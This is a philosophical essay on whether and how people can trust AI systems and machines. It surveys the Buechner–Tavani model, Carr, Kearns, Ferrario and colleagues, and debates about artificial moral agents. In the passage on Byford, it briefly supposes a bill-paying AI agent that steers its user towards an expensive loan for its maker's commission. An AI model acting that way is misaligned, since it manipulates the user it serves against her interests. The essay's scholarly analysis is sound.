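The fallacy of division is the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A jury can reach a fair verdict even if one juror is a bigot, and a patient can trust a hospital without trusting the program that allocates its beds. The other mistake is to treat trust as transitive, passing from one person to the next. Ana trusts Ben to feed her cat, and Ben may trust his teenage son to do it, but Ana may have asked Ben because she doesn't want the boy in her flat.

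Ryan accuses Buechner and Tavani of moving too quickly from trust in a whole to trust in its parts. In their example of an eBay auction, he says, users trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud but only rely on the website and its algorithms. He also says their airline example appears to contradict their position. If we resent the airline for bad service, and not its individual employees, then we trusted the whole and not its parts, and the same should go for a company and its AI. Ryan's charge of contradiction is too strong, because we can trust both a whole and some of its parts. But the example doesn't support trust in the parts, which is what Tavani needs.

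Carr suggests that default trust spreads through the ease, comfort and safety with which a person lives in the zone. This suggestion avoids both fallacies but doesn't single out the machines, since a commuter is as much at ease with the ceiling and the handrails as with the software that spaces the trains.

Carr's rival theory, context-based trust, is more precise. Trust spreads from the agents we deal with to the remote agents on which they depend for the task, as in his example of the astronaut. It spreads because dependence is transitive, not because trust itself is. If the water supply depends on a pump and the pump depends on a controller, then the water supply depends on the controller. Carr also limits how far trust spreads. Trusting a man to do something doesn't mean trusting the parents who produced him. If he can't do it without depending on them, we trust them too, but only not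 to make it impossible.

But Carr's rule ignores what the person thinks of the remote agent. Suppose Ben can't look after the cat without an AI app that plans its meals, and Ana thinks the app is dreadful. The rule implies that Ana trusts the app. Yet Carr defines trust as a decision to expect something of an agent, based on a belief that the agent is trustworthy, and Ana has made no such decision about the app.

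Trusting a zone is not enough for trusting a particular machine in it, because the person must also expect something of the machine, though she needn't know which machine it is. A shopper can expect whatever screens her payment not to treat her as a thief without reason, just as a passenger expects whoever is behind her not to shove. This use of Buechner and Tavani's idea of a generic individual seems the best way to complete the argument from default trust. But the shopper's expectation doesn't make the program responsible, and only the bank can answer for the mistake if the program wrongly blocks her card.

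### Self-trust and the substantial self

In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner adds two conditions to the original five. The sixth replaces B with A throughout, so A has a normative expectation that A will do something, is responsible for doing it, and so on. Under the seventh, anyone who satisfies the sixth has self-trust. On the revised model, people can't trust others unless they trust themselves.

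In an argument about competence, Buechner describes a student who has learned to infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", and always does it correctly, but doesn't know why the rule works. Her teacher can reasonably accept her conclusions, but she can't reasonably accept them herself. If a friend offers to explain the rule, she has to judge whether the friend deserves her trust, and she can't reasonably accept that judgement unless she is worthy of her own trust. To avoid a regress, Buechner says that self-trust can begin with perception. Someone who sees a tree in ordinary conditions can reasonably accept that it is there.

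He also argues that people change, and that someone who couldn't trust her later self to carry out her plans wouldn't understand what it is to trust anyone else. He cites Ulysses and the Sirens to show that we can have normative expectations of our later selves. But the story seems to count against him. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he trusts them and doesn't trust himself to resist the song.

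Buechner considers a similar objection and replies that self-trust concerns a person's basic competence in reasoning, without which she couldn't understand trust. This claim is plausible but much weaker than his sixth condition, since Ulysses reasons well about his own coming failure.

Buechner thinks self-trust requires a substantial self, one that persists through physical and mental change and owns a person's thoughts and actions. He contrasts this with Derek Parfit's view that a person's survival consists in psychological links, such as overlapping memories. These links can weaken until it is unclear whether the later person is the same one. Buechner argues that, on Parfit's view, it would be imprudent to trust one's future self, who might be somebody else. He adds that resentment needs a target, and that a series of memories can't be blamed for anything.

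The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a network of programs crashes and engineers restore it. Buechner thinks that if only convention determines which restored program is which, a user can't justify expecting anything of a particular one. Programmers could probably reproduce Parfit's psychological links in a machine, but on Buechner's view this wouldn't make trust possible. Whether they could build a substantial self is an open question, perhaps as hard as whether they could build consciousness. Buechner conjectures that a machine doesn't need such a self as long as it has the *concept* of one and can use it in reasoning about trust.

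Taken literally, the new conditions don't threaten Tavani's claim, because they apply to A, the one who trusts. If a patient trusts a care robot, she needs self-trust and the robot doesn't. The robot would need it too if trust had to be mutual, and Buechner calls trust reciprocal. But Carr points out that we can trust an autopilot that can't trust anyone.

Buechner's demand for someone to resent does apply to the machine, but it also seems to rule out trusting an airline, which Buechner and Tavani say we can do. An airline can replace its staff, its planes and even its name, and we settle whether it is the same airline largely by convention and company law, so it presumably has no substantial self. Buechner needs to explain why a machine should have to meet a higher standard.

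His conjecture creates a different difficulty. He also says that a machine must explicitly know some model of trust before we can trust it to reason properly about trust. He requires the same of people when they reason about trust, though not when they simply trust someone. A language model that can discuss selves and promises might meet these requirements, but a program that only checks card numbers would not, because it has no concept of a self and no model of trust. Yet such programs carry out the online payments that Buechner and Tavani use as their standard case, and Tavani's lower levels would have to cover simple machines like these.

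## Designing moral machines and later uses of the paper

A program that only checks card numbers would fail Buechner's later requirements, but Tavani seems to expect much less of simple machines. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) describe what he thinks trust rests on at each level. Trust in ethical-impact agents rests on predictable and reliable behaviour, and does not require crediting the machine with moral understanding. Trust in implicit ethical agents rests on the features that designers built in to prevent harm. Trust in explicit ethical agents rests on confidence that they can apply ethical principles. Only full ethical agents can receive the deep trust that people place in one another.

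Tavani's three variables suggest that a higher level of trust does not always reflect greater ethical ability in the machine, though a designer could assume that adding this ability is how to earn more trust. If more autonomy and more risk put a relationship at a higher level, the level can rise without the machine getting any better, and a careful designer will often want to lower it.

### What a designer can change

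Designers have most control over autonomy. The designer of the AI agent that pays bills from its user's accounts, for example, can let it pay whatever it judges to be due, make it ask before spending more than £100, or let it only draft payments for the user to send. With each restriction, the user trusts the agent with less and does more herself. Less autonomy isn't always safer, though. In Carr's example, an autopilot that can't abandon a landing has less autonomy than one that can, but it is less safe in fog.

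Designers also decide whether a machine keeps learning after its release. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (*In AI We Trust Incrementally*, 2019) suggest that a program that learns can't be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless someone controls the learning well enough. They point out that developers often retrain such systems, so the same customer may get a different result next month. A user whose agent has paid her bills correctly for a year may therefore be trusting it because of an earlier version's record. Designers should at least tell her when the agent changes.

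Designers control only part of the risk. They can add protections. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, give the examples of lawnmowers with guards and lift doors with sensors. Designers can also restrict where people use a machine. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this does no harm because it only plays Go. The rest of the risk comes from the user's circumstances. A £100 limit protects a well-paid user from serious loss, but someone else might need that £100 for a month's food. Even with a gentler grip, a care robot is more dangerous to a frail man with brittle bones.

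It is harder to say what a designer should do about directness. A bank could make customers' interaction with its fraud-screening program more direct by giving the program a name and letting customers chat with it. De Laat, in *Trusting the (ro)botic other*, prefers a less direct arrangement in which robots and people work as a team and the human operators deal with outside users. He thinks that trust in the robots within the team will remain non-normative, but that outsiders may well come to trust the team in the normative sense. This seems the better design, because users can complain to people who can answer for a mistake, which chatting with the fraud program doesn't allow. If so, making a user's contact with the machine less direct can help produce a relationship closer to trust in the full sense.

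Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf took up the developer's side of the question in 2011 and classified trust differently. As Ferrario and colleagues report, they defined it as a decision to delegate something important to another party in pursuit of a goal. They distinguished eight kinds of trust by whether the trustor is human or artificial, whether the trustee is human or artificial, and whether the two meet physically or communicate electronically. In four of them, the trustor is a machine, a case that Tavani's levels of human trust leave out.

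How two parties communicate is also different from how directly they interact. Someone typing to a bank's AI system deals with it directly but electronically. A developer can use the eight kinds to identify which sort of relationship to plan for, but the kinds don't depend on autonomy or risk, so a robot that fetches slippers falls in the same class as one that lifts patients. Trust in machines also meets the definition easily. A program that picks the more reliable of two suppliers has delegated something that matters to its goal, and neither it nor the supplier's program needs to be responsible for anything.

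### Does a machine need ethical reasoning of its own?

If Song and colleagues describe the levels correctly, the answer is no at the two lower levels and yes above them. Some machine ethicists have wanted more than the lower levels offer. They argue that building artificial moral agents, machines that reason about moral questions without human help at the time, would increase public trust in autonomous machines.

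Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this argument and the other reasons machine ethicists give. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its handlers train it to be safe, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. The human operator still makes the decision, even though lives depend on the call.

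They also ask whether the public should trust the algorithm, its designer, or the development process. Trusting the algorithm would require opening it to scrutiny, trusting designers would require a code of conduct, and trusting the process would require standards and certificates, like those behind a Fairtrade label. None of these measures requires the machine to reason morally. That seems to me the strongest part of their case, since airline passengers already rely on autopilots that don't reason morally.

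Their charge of inconsistency is less convincing. Machine ethicists say complex robots need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can't expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted. But we can know the limits of a machine's behaviour without knowing the details. AlphaGo's designers knew it would make a legal move even though they couldn't predict which one. Also, on Buechner's account, the purpose of trust is to help us cope with what we can't foresee.

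That observation supports the best argument for giving some machines ethical reasoning. Built-in protections cover the cases designers foresaw, but a robot chauffeur will meet others. Johnny-Bot refuses to run a red light even when its passenger needs to get to a hospital. A human chauffeur might also refuse, but only after looking at the junction and asking how ill the passenger was.

Song and colleagues describe a Confucian idea of trustworthiness, *xìn*, that captures the difference. A person with this virtue doesn't keep every promise. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend is right to withhold that help after discovering that the friend has committed murder. By this standard, Johnny-Bot's refusal would show trustworthiness only if it came from judgement rather than a fixed rule. Song and colleagues think we can't easily ascribe *xìn* to AI, because it requires sincerity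 and a real commitment to what one says.

A machine's ability to reason creates its own dangers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. A car that could weigh her danger against the danger to other drivers might let her drive. But it would have to judge whether she was telling the truth, and drunk drivers would have a reason to lie about being in danger. In another example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Refusing may protect the person's health, but it also interferes with an adult's choice about what to drink at home.

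In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson defend machine ethics on different grounds. They hold that the public's trust depends on transparency and consistency. In their approach, the machine learns an ethical principle that governs all its behaviour, and the learning process has to resolve any contradictions. This answers the worry about unpredictability, because people can find out the principle before they depend on the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had already objected that moral consistency benefits the public only if we know the moral truths in advance. That objection is too strong, because people value a judge who treats like cases alike even when they think some of the rulings are wrong. But a machine that consistently applies a bad principle will repeat the same mistake wherever its maker sells it.

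Ben Byford, another contributor to the *Responses*, thinks that people who lose trust in an algorithm have often really lost trust in the intentions behind it. Suppose the bill-paying agent steers its user towards an expensive loan because the lender pays the agent's maker a commission. A module for solving moral dilemmas wouldn't help if the maker had exempted commissions from it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the related point that the developers are always a third party between the human and the machine. Most recent research on trust in technology accordingly covers trust in the developers as well as in the system. Tavani's variables describe the person, the machine and their interaction, but not the developer.

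Ethical reasoning may make a machine better at some jobs and so give us more reason to rely on it. But the ability to reason ethically doesn't make the machine answerable to us. Although an explicit ethical agent that judged wrongly could explain its reasoning, the user would still complain to the manufacturer.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted developers to describe robots as "safe" instead of moral, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. "Safe" would be a useful term for a machine that only has protections built in, but it would fit badly for one that weighs one person's interests against another's, since such a machine can be safe for its owner and unfair to everyone else.

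### Keeping the machine and dropping responsibility

Two later theories build partly on the Buechner–Tavani model but leave out responsibility, which avoids the problem it raises. Both discuss the 2011 paper, but neither cites Tavani's 2015 paper.

Ferrario and colleagues object that the 2011 account is "moralized". They consider it notoriously difficult to ascribe moral obligations to unspecified individuals or to a whole system. Their own model uses control, by which they mean gathering or processing further information about whether the trustee is reliable. A person has *simple trust* in something if she is willing to rely on it and plans to do so without control. She has *reflective trust* if she believes it is trustworthy, meaning that its properties give her good reason to rely on it without control. If she has both, her trust is *paradigmatic*.

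They illustrate this with Diana, a data scientist who helps build an AI product for a company. She understands the models, so she can have paradigmatic trust in their predictions, but she knows little about the company's business, so she may have only simple trust that the product will serve the company's commercial goals. Customers may also have simple trust, perhaps with a weak belief, based on the brand, that the product is trustworthy.

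Tavani's levels and these three forms of trust can apply to the same case, because the levels describe a relationship and the forms describe a state of mind. Suppose two frail men let a care robot lift them, one because he has studied its safety record and the other because he needs the toilet at three in the morning. Autonomy, risk and directness may be the same for both, but only the first man has reflective trust. Ferrario and colleagues measure reflective trust by how confident the person is in the belief, which gives a way to measure the degree of trust that Tavani's variables don't provide.

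People can also believe a machine is trustworthy without being willing to rely on it. In an experiment published in 2026, people put moral questions to Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. Both versions scored high for moral competence, though they fell short by not justifying their answers. The participants considered them trustworthy but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. This looks like reflective trust without simple trust, but it may only reflect that calling a machine trustworthy on a questionnaire carries no risk, while relying on it might. The missing justifications are the more useful finding for a designer, since Moor proposed the ability to justify decisions as a test for explicit ethical agents.

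Ferrario and colleagues warn that "trustworthy" can mean only trustworthy relative to the alternatives. A family deep in debt may have good reason to trust an unknown babysitter because it can't afford anyone else. An inaccurate AI system can be trustworthy in the same sense for a company with no better option. They conclude that making AI relatively trustworthy isn't a worthwhile moral goal, and that it is often better to improve people's alternatives. If a care home has no night staff, its residents have a reason to trust the robot because they have no one else to rely on.

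A drawback of this model is that it no longer separates trust from reliance in the way Holton and Walker did. The man who leaves for work when his neighbour passes the window never checks whether she is punctual, so he has simple trust in her, although she has no obligation to him. The model also has the odd implication that designing a machine to be transparent supports trust only if people eventually stop checking it. A log of every payment gives a user evidence that her bill-paying agent is trustworthy, but if she reads the log after each payment, she isn't trusting the agent in the full sense.

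Kearns argues that trust depends on the setting. He lent his car to a friend who had learned to drive in a suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive, but not in the city. He concludes that trust has four parts: A trusts B to do X in context C. On his definition, A trusts B in this way if A treats B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends and, given the context, has an unquestioning attitude about whether B will do it. He takes the unquestioning attitude from Nguyen. He adds the condition about ends because a despot's aide may be certain that his master will invade a neighbouring country and dread it, and it would be strange to say that the aide trusts him to invade.

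Kearns uses a case at a road junction to argue that machines can be trustees. A driver sees a Tesla signalling a right turn and decides to go straight across. The Tesla's windscreen is tinted, so she can't tell whether a person or the car's Autopilot software is driving. She acts the same way in either case, and Kearns finds it implausible that her trust would become mere reliance if the driver's seat turned out to be empty. But the same behaviour can come from different attitudes. Ana may go away for the week whether she has left her cat with Ben or with an automatic feeder, yet trust Ben and only rely on the feeder. The driver at the junction may be assuming that a person is driving the Tesla and trusting that person.

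Kearns's notion of context helps with a problem that Tavani's variables leave unsolved. A context can include what the person believes about the trustee's record, so it distinguishes between two identical care robots when the person knows that one of them has dropped two residents. It can't include a hidden fault, because Kearns allows only facts about the person who trusts and that person's beliefs. Tavani's notion of risk presumably covers the fault whether or not anyone knows of it. A designer needs to consider both the fault, which determines whether the man falls, and his beliefs, which determine whether he lets the robot lift him.

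Kearns also shows why the same explanation won't suit every user. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease can highlight the parts of an image that led to its diagnosis, and an ophthalmologist can judge whether those are the right parts. Kearns says he couldn't tell a lesion from dust on the lens, so he would put more weight on how often the software's diagnoses had matched those of experts.

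### How later authors use the levels

Most authors who mention Tavani's argument, including Viehoff and Ryan, treat it as an example of the view that people can trust machines. De Laat lists the paper in his references alongside two that Tavani wrote with Buechner, but he holds that trust in present-day artificial agents is non-normative. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't cite it, even though they write about trust and moral machines.

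Song and colleagues make more use of the levels themselves. They match the notion of trust that Zanotti and colleagues propose for AI to Tavani's first three levels, and trust between people to the fourth. The match isn't exact, because Song and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate a basic tool with no ethical reasoning, whereas Zanotti and colleagues refuse to extend their notion of trust to thermostats.

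They also cite Tavani for the claim that an AI system's failure can disappoint us but not betray us, because only full moral agents can betray. This claim applies what he concedes about Johnny-Bot to every machine on the first three levels. By Baier's test, those levels would then involve only reliance, not trust, and the fourth would include no machine that clearly exists.

According to Song and colleagues, Fabio Fossa calls Tavani's approach "thought-provoking" but "too coarse-grained", because it passes over important differences between trusting people and trusting artefacts. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, explains his reasoning. People can choose their own goals, so when someone we trusted chooses badly, we can demand a justification and take offence. Artefacts have only the purposes that their designers gave them,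 and their failures are malfunctions. If Fossa is right, adding more levels wouldn't solve the problem, because people and machines don't belong on the same scale.

Donati doesn't cite Tavani but similarly places trust on a spectrum, with machines such as self-driving cars between people and inanimate objects. She contrasts a car that swerves towards one pedestrian instead of another with a bookshelf that collapses. Much of this contrast comes from the stakes, but a bridge can also kill people and is still just an object. Donati considers a landmine as a counterexample and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. Her spectrum thus depends on autonomy and risk, two of Tavani's variables. It has the same gap as his account, because a weapon that selects its own target is more worrying than a landmine but no more able to take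 responsibility for the deaths.

Song and colleagues respond to that gap by attributing trustworthiness to a network that includes the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding legal and social institutions. Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill can then say that the software is merely reliable while the network as a whole deserves trust. This comes close to diffuse default trust in an airline, with the advantage that Song and colleagues specify which parts of the system must do what.

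They also propose a way to combine qualities that have no common unit. They rank the qualities in order of priority, set a minimum for each, and measure each on its own scale instead of adding up a score. A hospital robot's excellent grip then couldn't compensate for a manufacturer that fell below the minimum for honesty about injuries. A similar rule could combine Tavani's variables. Simple addition gave a passenger whose autopilot lands in fog the same score as a customer withdrawing £50. A rule that considered risk first, and ranked every relationship with a serious chance of death above those without one, would separate the two before considering autonomy or directness.
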